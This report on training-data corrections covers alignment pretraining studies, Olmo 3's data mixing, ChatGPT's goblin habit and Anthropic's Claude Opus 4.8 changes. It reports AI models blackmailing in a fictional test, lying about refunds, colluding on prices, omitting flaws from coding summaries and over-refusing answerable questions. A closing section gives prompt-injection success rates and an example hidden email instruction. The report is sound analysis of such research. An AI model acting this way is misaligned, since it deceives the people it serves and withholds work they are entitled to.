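After post-training, filtering lowered the rate from 34.9% to 30.8% without good examples but raised it from 13.2% to 15.6% with them. With both good examples and the added instruction, filtering lowered the rate from 9.3% to 7.3%. Differences this small and inconsistent could easily be due to chance. Tice and colleagues conclude that when good examples are available, filtering is not worth its complexity and the risk of losing useful text. Their results support this for their own filter and test.

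The first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, could not separate the effect of adding good examples from the effect of filtering, because its only main model with good examples had also trained on filtered data. Several readers asked for a model with good examples and no filter, and the revised paper includes one. Without that result, a developer might have filtered out over 9% of a corpus for almost no benefit.

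### Costs and other changes in behavior

Tice and colleagues gave the finished models seven tests of general ability. The unfiltered model averaged 49%, compared with 45% for the model given good examples throughout training and 47% for the one given them late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but scores on some tests fell much more. With good examples throughout, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, where guessing scores 50%. With the examples added late, MMLU scores fell from 53% to 47%.

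It is not clear that the documents caused these losses. The model that combined good examples with filtering matched the unfiltered model on PIQA, at 66%, but scored 24% on grade-school mathematics, compared with the unfiltered model's 35%. Chance variation between training runs could also be responsible. Each full run cost about $35,000, so the team could not afford repeats with different seeds, and the paper's error bars reflect only differences between prompts. Such variation is unlikely to explain a 36-point fall in misaligned choices, but it might explain a 4-point loss of ability.

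Filtering worsened the results of a personality test. The filtered model chose more answers associated with narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned too little about how an AI should behave and was answering closer to random. Training on examples of good AI behavior lowered the scores for psychopathy and manipulativeness. Post-training removed most of these differences.

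Good examples also failed to protect models from later harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. The two versions of the paper report different results for harmless fine-tuning. In the first, further training on coding and multiple-choice questions largely undid the benefits of post-training for the unfiltered model. The revised experiments used different data and more fine-tuning, and showed no such reversal.

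### How closely the tests resemble the documents

Tice and colleagues conclude that text about AI influences how models behave, and they recommend adding good examples to pretraining alongside the usual post-training. They warn against treating their results as evidence that adding these examples is enough to produce safe systems.

The models may have learned only which answers are expected on questions like these. The documents describe the same scenarios as the article questions and explain the right choice. The textbook questions partly test this explanation, since they had no matching documents and the effect was just as strong. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover similar risks.

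Results with fiction somewhat support the narrower reading. Tice and colleagues also trained models on classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and on stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both were much less effective than the targeted documents, even though the rewritten novels totaled 881 million tokens. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked better mainly because they resemble the test. Another possibility is that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, which leaves less about how the AI makes decisions.

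OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents' effects on tasks further from their subject matter. OpenAI trained three versions of a model the size of its o4-mini, two on about 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad examples and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics and coding, but no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

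OpenAI found no significant difference in general ability either. It suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which would explain why bad examples sometimes helped. The documents may also make the model better at recognizing tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behavior elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on alignment compared with post-training. OpenAI's results fit that view, but they cover only one kind of document, added at one stage. *Social Priors* (2026) also used these documents, with the open model Qwen3-32B, but states that this was not a reproduction of the original experiment.

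### Later experiments and company use

Other teams have since written documents about the principles a model should follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given the same later fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification their midtraining documents described.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show that such effects can be fragile. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading runs according to a fair but sometimes expensive charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice also had the lowest price. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored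 the lowest price reduced this to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change. The drop is large, but most of these results come from single training runs.

Anthropic uses a related method in its products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that act accordingly. In experiments, training on a large set of such documents reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so it is less likely here that the model improved because its training data closely resembled the test. The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. Unlike OpenAI's, this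 reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, which may partly explain why the two companies' results differ.

The same account describes a problem with training that resembles the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

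Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied its new techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. They disclose the amounts used in experiments, including 14 million tokens of stories in an early test and over 300 million tokens of mixed documents in a later one, but not the amounts used in any production model. They also give no figures for how the documents affect general ability.

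Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) reports side effects more openly. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini's good traits and on example conversations that showed them. Early attempts at midtraining often severely reduced the model's abilities, and the team went many weeks without a positive result. Conversations meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague made it ask all the time, even when the request was "What is 1+1?". Training on conversations without tool use sometimes made it worse at using tools, and some safety tests could misclassify these failures as principled refusals.

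Mixing in ordinary training conversations reduced these problems, and the final models showed no significant loss of ability. The team also built a tool that searches a dataset for overused patterns before training, because these can be hard to spot when each example looks reasonable on its own. Google DeepMind does not say how many tokens of documents it used, so readers cannot tell how much material led to the problems.

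## Olmo 3: a published recipe for mixing and repeating data

Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe the kinds of text they add to training data, but not how much of it goes into their products. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes both the kinds and the amounts for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters that it released in late 2025. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of training and provide the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

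The main correction is to the data mixture, which has a far larger share of code and math than the available text does. The developers chose the mixture by experiment and published results for several alternatives they rejected.

### What the developers published

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl and reported how many each filter removed. Rules about length removed 40% of them, symbols 22%, and repetition within a page 13%. Removing duplicates then cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Adding academic PDFs, code and other sources produced a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion. The team released both the pool and the mixture, so outsiders can examine what the mixture leaves out, as the C4 audit recommended.

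The record also includes error rates for the classifier that sorted web pages into 24 topics. The classifier was right about 76% of the time but found only 58% of the pages with adult content, so each topic's share is approximate.

Even a record this detailed contains mistakes. According to a footnote, the mixture's document counts include only unique documents, but the mixture has 526 million code documents and the pool has only 167 million. The code count must therefore include copies.

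### How Olmix chooses the shares

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) explain the mixing method in *Olmix*. They divide the data into *domains*, such as web pages on one topic or code in one programming language, and look for the proportions that give the best test results. Trying many mixtures on a full-size model would take far too much compute, so they use small *proxy models* with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens.

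Each proxy model is trained on a different mixture, drawn at random around the *natural* shares, which are proportional to each domain's size. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxy models for m domains, or 75 for 24 topics. To check whether results from such small models hold for larger ones, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on some of the same mixtures. The mixtures ranked similarly at both sizes, with a correlation of about 0.9. Models with 1 million parameters were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.73.

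They then score every proxy model on 52 tasks in math, code and question answering. The score is in *bits per byte*, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Lower is better. For each task i, they fit a formula that predicts the score from the shares:

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of domain j, cᵢ is a floor that no mixture can get below, and Aᵢⱼ describes how domain j affects task i. Suppose that, for a coding task, A is 3 lower for Python than for web pages about religion. Moving 10 percentage points of the mixture from religion to Python then multiplies the part of the score above the floor by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. The fitted values of A are in effect a table of estimated side effects, with one entry for each pair of domain and task.

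The last step is to find the shares that minimize the average predicted score, with a small penalty for moving away from the natural shares. Chen and colleagues added the penalty because the predictions are imperfect, and the mixture with the very best predicted score did worse in a 1-billion-parameter model. The shares must also satisfy

pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R

where Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain j, R is the number of tokens in the whole training run, and k is the most times the developer is willing to repeat a domain.

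Datasets kept changing while Olmo 3 was in development. To avoid recalculating the whole mix each time, the team froze the relative shares of unchanged domains and recalculated only the rest. In a simulated project with five such changes, this achieved 95% of the improvement from full recalculation, using 216 proxy models instead of 832. For Olmo 3 itself, Ettinger and colleagues chose the shares of web topics using a different web corpus because their own was not ready, and they expected the results to carry over.

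The two accounts of the method differ in some details. Ettinger and colleagues mention five proxy models per domain and a limit of about four to seven repetitions, while Chen and colleagues recommend about three proxy models per domain and mostly test a limit of four repetitions. Anyone reproducing the mixture has to check the released code.

### Shares before and after mixing

The table compares the pool with the final pretraining mixture. The pool shares and the last column are calculated from the published token counts.

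| Source | Share of pool | Share of mixture | Tokens in mixture per token in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Math web pages | 0.37% | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Ettinger and colleagues tested the new balance of web topics in models with 1 billion parameters. Compared with the natural shares, it improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte but made 13 of 54 tasks worse, none by more than 0.035. Few published data corrections report side effects measured against a comparison run. This one does, but only for the kinds of task that the mixture was meant to improve.

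Chen and colleagues list the shares of individual topics for their simulated project, which assumed a training run of 1 trillion tokens. The table shows some of the 64 domains in two mixtures, one made by recalculating all shares after every change to the data and the other by reusing some earlier shares.

| Domain | Natural share | All shares recalculated | Some shares reused |
|---|---|---|---|
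| Math web pages | 0.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Python code | 0.3% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Web pages on science, math and technology | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Web pages on politics | 9.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| PDFs on politics | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Web pages on religion | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Web pages on social life | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| PDFs on transportation | 0.3% | 0.2% | 6.9% |

Math made up 13.6% of both mixtures because the repetition limit allowed no more. The domain has 34.06 billion tokens, and four times that is 13.6% of 1 trillion. In a run of 5.9 trillion tokens, the same limit would allow only 2.3%. A domain's share can depend as much on how much text exists as on how useful it is, so a record needs to state the limit.

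The two methods improved the average score by nearly the same amount, 12.2% and 12.0%, so task scores hardly differ between their mixtures. But one mixture has three times as much web text about politics and religion as the second, while the second has about 20 times as much academic writing about politics. If the amount or kind of political text affects how a model discusses politics, choosing a mixture by its task scores would determine that behavior almost by accident.

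### Repeating the best pages

The mixing method sets how much text to take from each topic but not which pages to use. Many developers score pages with a quality classifier and keep those above a threshold, which Ettinger and colleagues call flat filtering. For Olmo 3, they instead used *quality-aware upsampling*, which discards the worst pages and repeats the best ones.

Suppose a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. A flat filter would keep one copy of the best 25%. With upsampling, the developer might instead use three copies of the best 5% (150 billion tokens) and one copy of the next 10% (100 billion).

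For Olmo 3, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each web topic. Above that point, the number of copies rises smoothly with quality, up to an average of seven for the top 5%. The curve is

f(x) = C(x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4))

where x is a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 to 1. A program searches for values of C, p and λ that produce the required number of tokens without exceeding the limit of seven.

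To test this, the team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They repeated text from the filtered datasets as often as it would have been repeated in the full-size run. Scores are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Web pages used | Average copies | Questions | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
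| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | Varies with quality | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Upsampling beat every flat filter on all three kinds of task. The size of the gain is less certain, because the team set the amount of text differently for upsampling than for the filters, which may have helped upsampling. In another experiment in the same report, upsampling without topic mixing scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809. These scores still beat every filter in the table, but the advantage over the best filter on code shrinks from 0.161 to 0.071.

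The quality score depends on the examples used to train the classifier. Here the good examples were mostly conversations with AI assistants and simple explanations from a Reddit forum, and the bad ones were ordinary web pages. The pages that appear up to seven times in Olmo 3's training data are therefore the ones most like an assistant's answers. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that quality filters changed the balance of men and women in web text much more than harm filters did. Repeating high-scoring pages could have a similar effect, which researchers could measure from the released data without training a model.

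### What repetition costs

A source's share can rise without repetition if the training run uses less text than the pool holds, as happened with Olmo 3's academic PDFs. Larger increases, such as those for code and math, mean repeating the source, and a model learns less from text it has already read. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated the loss from more than 400 training runs. If a model reads U unique tokens once and then repeats them r times, they are worth about as much as

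D′ = U + U · r* · (1 − e^(−r/r*))

fresh tokens. The constant r* came out at about 15. D′ resembles a poll's effective sample size, but it comes from measured losses instead of from the weights alone.

Olmo 3's math pages are a convenient example. The mixture has 152 billion tokens from a source of 34.1 billion, so the model read the source about 4.5 times, which makes r about 3.5. The formula gives

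D′ = 34.1 × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3.5/15))) ≈ 140 billion

The 152 billion tokens were thus worth about 140 billion fresh ones, a loss of 8%. Seven copies of a page would be worth 5.9 fresh pages, 40 copies would be worth about 15, and no number of copies could be worth more than 16. These figures are approximate because Muennighoff and colleagues repeated whole datasets, whereas Olmo 3 repeated parts of a larger mixture.

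The best-known result in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" is that training on the same data up to four times gives almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of unique data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with only 0.5% higher loss than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

Newer measurements show that the cost also depends on how much training each parameter gets. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with runs on fresh data in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

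2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. That is four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives nine passes. The limit of seven copies therefore looks reasonable, if the formula still holds for a model about 90 times larger than any used to derive it.

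Chai and Xiong also found a flaw in the older formula, which treats repeated data as sometimes useless but never harmful. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the model ended up worse than one that had read the same data only once. The number of passes does not fully determine the harm, because loss also rose when they concentrated the repeats on fewer documents or replayed blocks of text one after another instead of spreading the copies out. A record of upsampling should therefore state which documents a developer repeated and how the copies were spaced, as well as the average number of copies.

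Quality-aware upsampling deliberately repeats the best pages more often, so it makes sense only if their quality outweighs the drawbacks of repetition. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues tested a similar tradeoff at Apple in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025). They repeated high-quality data until it matched the size of a more loosely filtered dataset. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), the repeated data could give better results when compute was low, but the Apple researchers only speculated about high compute.

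### Training without any filter

Mohri and colleagues ran their own tests with high compute and concluded that "the best data filter is no data filter". They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which required common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. The strictest, the full process behind the DCLM-Baseline dataset, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data as needed, until further training stopped helping, and measured loss on three other collections of text.

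The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. From 330 million parameters upward, models eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues also tested that filter with 100 million tokens. The unfiltered sample still produced better results once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

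Mohri and colleagues found that even adding web pages with the words in random order eventually made a 330-million-parameter model better than one trained without them. The exception was a run in which scrambled pages outnumbered the originals eight to one, and it was still improving when it stopped. With twice as much scrambled text as ordinary text, however, the model lost its advantage in predicting the first word of a document, where it cannot tell whether the page is scrambled. The average loss did not show this side effect.

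Unfiltered data needs far more compute to outperform filtered data when the collection is larger. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat training on data filtered with RefinedWeb, a common filter, but about ten passes over 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. Counted the same way, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ operations, a millionth of that estimate.

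This difference in scale largely reconciles the two results. Olmo 3's developers had more text than they had the compute to train on, so they benefited from choosing the best of it. A developer with a million times the compute would soon run out of good text and have to repeat it many times, and new text of poor quality may then help more than another copy. The flat filters in the Olmo 3 table hint at this, since the top 5% of pages, repeated 11 times, gave the worst score on questions.

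The experiments also tested different choices. Mohri and colleagues kept or discarded text but never gave any of it extra weight. Ettinger and colleagues did not test an unfiltered version, and their pool was already much cleaner than raw Common Crawl. Neither team tried repeating the best pages while keeping all the rest, which might beat both approaches at high compute.

The advice to use "no data filter" also applies only to developers who want the lowest loss. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out hazardous biology to make their models worse at it, and they would still have that reason to filter if they had more compute. Mohri and colleagues did not test whether unfiltered models were ruder, more biased or more dangerous.

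### Side effects on knowledge and behavior

Olmo 3's developers did look for some side effects. During midtraining, they tested candidate datasets by training an existing model further on half new data and half web text. With 25 billion tokens of a blend containing rewritten Python code, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 21.5% to 35.1%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56.6% to 54.3%. Math datasets written to resemble a particular test caused the largest MMLU losses per token. Ettinger and colleagues call this "overcooking", meaning that the model specializes at the expense of general ability.

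These comparisons use the model before the extra training as the baseline, so part of the MMLU loss may come from the additional web text or the training schedule. For question-and-answer data, the team used a better baseline, a run of the same length on web text alone. Training on questions written from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score by 3 points relative to that run.

None of the tasks used to choose the pretraining mixture measures manners, political slant or honesty. The team also dropped some tests because their results were too noisy to guide decisions. That is sensible when choosing a mixture, but the dropped tests could be the ones that would reveal a side effect. Testing the finished assistant for honesty would not show whether the mixture had affected it without a comparison model trained on different proportions of the data.

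The proxy models could provide some of the missing evidence with little compute. Bits per byte can measure the probability a model assigns to any given text, so developers could compare polite and rude replies, or honest and dishonest ones. They could then fit the same formula to the results to estimate how each domain affects these tendencies. The estimates might not carry over to a finished assistant, since a model with 30 million parameters can hardly hold a conversation and post-training changes behavior a great deal. A good test would be to train larger models on the two mixtures with very different amounts of political text and give both the same post-training.

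Outsiders can run such experiments because the data, code and checkpoints are public. Researchers have already removed parts of Olmo's fine-tuning data to see how its behavior changes. The release includes a sample mixture of about 150 billion tokens for people who cannot afford a full training run.

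## Two company accounts of corrections: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8

Outsiders can investigate how Olmo 3's training data affect its behavior because the data are public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, so outsiders learn about corrections mainly from what the companies choose to publish. In spring 2026, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins, and Anthropic explained why it had left a training component out of Claude Opus 4.8.

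In both cases, the developer added training to change a model's behavior, discovered a side effect, and made another correction to remove it. That later correction can have side effects too. Anthropic reported some, while OpenAI published no tests for them.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, and until March 2026 one of the options was "Nerdy". Choosing it gave the model an instruction to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow this instruction, rewarding responses that suited the personality. Adding this reward was itself a correction because it changed the scoring. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reward unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

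OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the investigation. OpenAI found that after the model's release, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

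With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI checked which responses contained the words. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The ratio between the rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response without that personality. But a third of all mentions came from outside it, so retiring the personality could not have solved the whole problem.

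### OpenAI's evidence for the cause

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare model responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score those with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

This percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16. If creature words had made no difference to the reward, they would score higher in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets only about 1% of the time. The preference is therefore probably real, though it could have been weak.

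OpenAI gave this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, so the reward did not by itself explain goblins in other responses. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the instruction during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they had tripled from 1% to 3% of responses with the instruction, they would have roughly tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

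OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because the same parameters produce both kinds of response. But any other training change that made the model more likely to mention creatures could have raised both rates together. A comparison run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

The habit could also return through the data, because developers often use a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Once the reward had made goblins more common, some responses that mentioned them could become SFT examples and reinforce the habit. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

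The search shows that the words had reached the SFT data, but not how much of the habit came from there, since OpenAI gives neither the number of examples nor a comparison with the data for earlier models. The possibility matters when documenting a correction, because a developer who removes a faulty reward may also have to clean the data that models wrote while the reward was in use.

### The corrections and why GPT-5.5 missed them

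OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. In training, it removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these corrections came too late for it.

OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. Mentions of goblins in its SFT data may explain the increase. But OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained with the Nerdy reward, so the increase is weak evidence for either the data or the reward as the cause.

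Employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress this. Users discovered the instruction after the release. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, it bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI published its explanation the following week. The instruction affects the model's behavior without changing its training, so a record should list it separately from the reward and the filter.

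OpenAI's account leaves out several figures needed to judge the problem and its solution. The most basic is how often the models mentioned goblins. A 175% rise could take mentions from 1 to 2.75 per 100,000 responses, which hardly anyone would notice, or from 1 to 2.75 per 1,000, which a frequent user might well notice.

OpenAI also doesn't say how much data it filtered out, or whether it deleted whole examples or only the sentences that mentioned creatures. It doesn't report how often a model mentioned goblins after training with both corrections. Even if it had, the figure would combine the effects of removing the reward and filtering the data.

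The filter could also have side effects. C4's blocklist removed medical and legal pages because they contained listed words, and creature words have ordinary uses too. People ask about trolls in Norse mythology or on internet forums, and about raccoons in their attics. OpenAI's finding about frogs shows that the company considered context when it identified the overused words, but the company does not say whether it also did so when filtering. A reasonable test would be to compare a filtered and an unfiltered model on questions about folklore, fantasy games and wildlife.

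The model may also replace goblins with another verbal habit. The variety of creatures in the SFT data suggests that the model had learned a playful way of writing, not just one word. A filter for creature words would not detect a habit that used different words.

### What Anthropic dropped from Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is more than 240 pages long and explains the correction in a few sentences, within a passage about tests by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates how AI models run simulated businesses. Anthropic dropped a component that had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI agents that try to cheat or exploit it. Anthropic writes that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

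"Contributed" is a weaker claim than "caused". Anthropic says it monitors how different "training environments" affect alignment, which suggests the component consisted of reinforcement learning tasks. But it doesn't say what the tasks were, how much of the training they made up, or how it discovered their effect. It may have trained versions of the model with and without the component, which would be good evidence, or inferred the effect from reading transcripts.

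Andon Labs had also seen deceptive and power-seeking conduct in Opus 4.6 and in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released to a small number of organizations. Anthropic mentions the component only for Opus 4.7, and only as an example. If the other two models did not have it, something else must have contributed to the behavior too.

### Lower earnings and fewer deceptions on Vending-Bench 2

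The removal hurt performance most clearly on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage stock and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Anthropic reports results at two settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
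|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to the removal. It says Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to scammers and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

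One would expect these weaknesses after dropping training on business and adversarial agents. Other problems fit that explanation less well. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

Andon Labs suggests that too much reasoning was partly to blame. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the software has to summarize the earlier part. Opus 4.8 at Max triggered more than twice as many of these summaries, which may have left out important details about its business.

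Given this explanation, the 73% loss is a poor measure of the removal's effect. It might be fairer to compare Opus 4.8 at High with Opus 4.7 at Max, which used similar amounts of reasoning; that gives a loss of 47%. Even this figure could include the effects of other changes in training, and Anthropic does not give a margin of error for any of the balances.

The removal also seems to have achieved much of what Anthropic wanted. Earlier models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found neither behavior in Opus 4.8. The model still joined price-fixing agreements, but less often than its predecessors. In one case it agreed to collude and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. In its summary, Anthropic says that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviors described in other recent system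 cards, and does not mention the price-fixing.

Andon Labs also found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of punishment, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had more often mentioned ethics. If this pattern is general, Opus 4.8 might behave worse when it expects no penalty. Counting deceptive acts in a simulation would then overstate how much its honesty had improved.

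### Honesty on other tests

Opus 4.8 also did much better than Opus 4.7 on several of Anthropic's own honesty tests. In one, Anthropic gave the model a record of a coding session in which something had gone wrong, such as a failed test or a missing feature, and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7% of cases.

The size of the improvement is less clear because the published figures conflict. The system card describes the 3.7% as a 5-fold drop from Mythos Preview's 27.6%, but 27.6 divided by 3.7 is about 7.5. It also describes the drop from Opus 4.7 as almost as large as the drop from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch announcement says Opus 4.8 was around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its code go unmentioned, which would put Opus 4.7 at about 15%. Since the two drops were similar in size, this fits a 5-fold drop from Mythos Preview better than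 a 7.5-fold one, so the 27.6% is probably the mistake.

In another test, Anthropic asked models how deliberately misleading code would behave. Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic also tested whether models would catch flawed data, and Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported misleading numbers from it.

Part of the change may be that Opus 4.8 more readily declines to answer when it is uncertain. On four tests of factual knowledge, this was the main reason it gave the fewest wrong answers of the six models Anthropic compared. Its number of right answers minus wrong answers was about the same as Opus 4.7's.

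This caution can go too far. In one test of social bias, on questions whose answers are stated outright in the passage, Opus 4.8 answered 72.1% correctly, compared with 81.3% for Opus 4.7. About 97% of Opus 4.8's errors were claims that the answer could not be determined. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.1%, so newer models were already doing worse before Anthropic dropped the component, and the further decline may not be a side effect of that change.

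Anthropic connects the removal only to the results on Vending-Bench, not to the improvements on its honesty tests. The two models must also have differed in other ways, because Opus 4.8 improved at tasks that the removal would hardly help with. For example, its score on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, rose from 9.9% to 15.5%. The blogger Willison notes that the training data for both models end in January 2026. Their pretraining may therefore have been similar, but the shared date is little evidence of what else changed in post-training.

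### Did the removal weaken resistance to prompt injection?

Opus 4.8 was also worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting some kinds of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An attacker might hide text in an email instructing the agent to forward private messages. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the models could reason first and had no additional safeguards.

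| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, within 100 attempts | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Coding, one attempt | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Coding, within 200 attempts | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| Computer use, one attempt | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Computer use, within 200 attempts | 7.1 | 50.0 |
| Browser use, all attempts | 40.0 | 31.5 |

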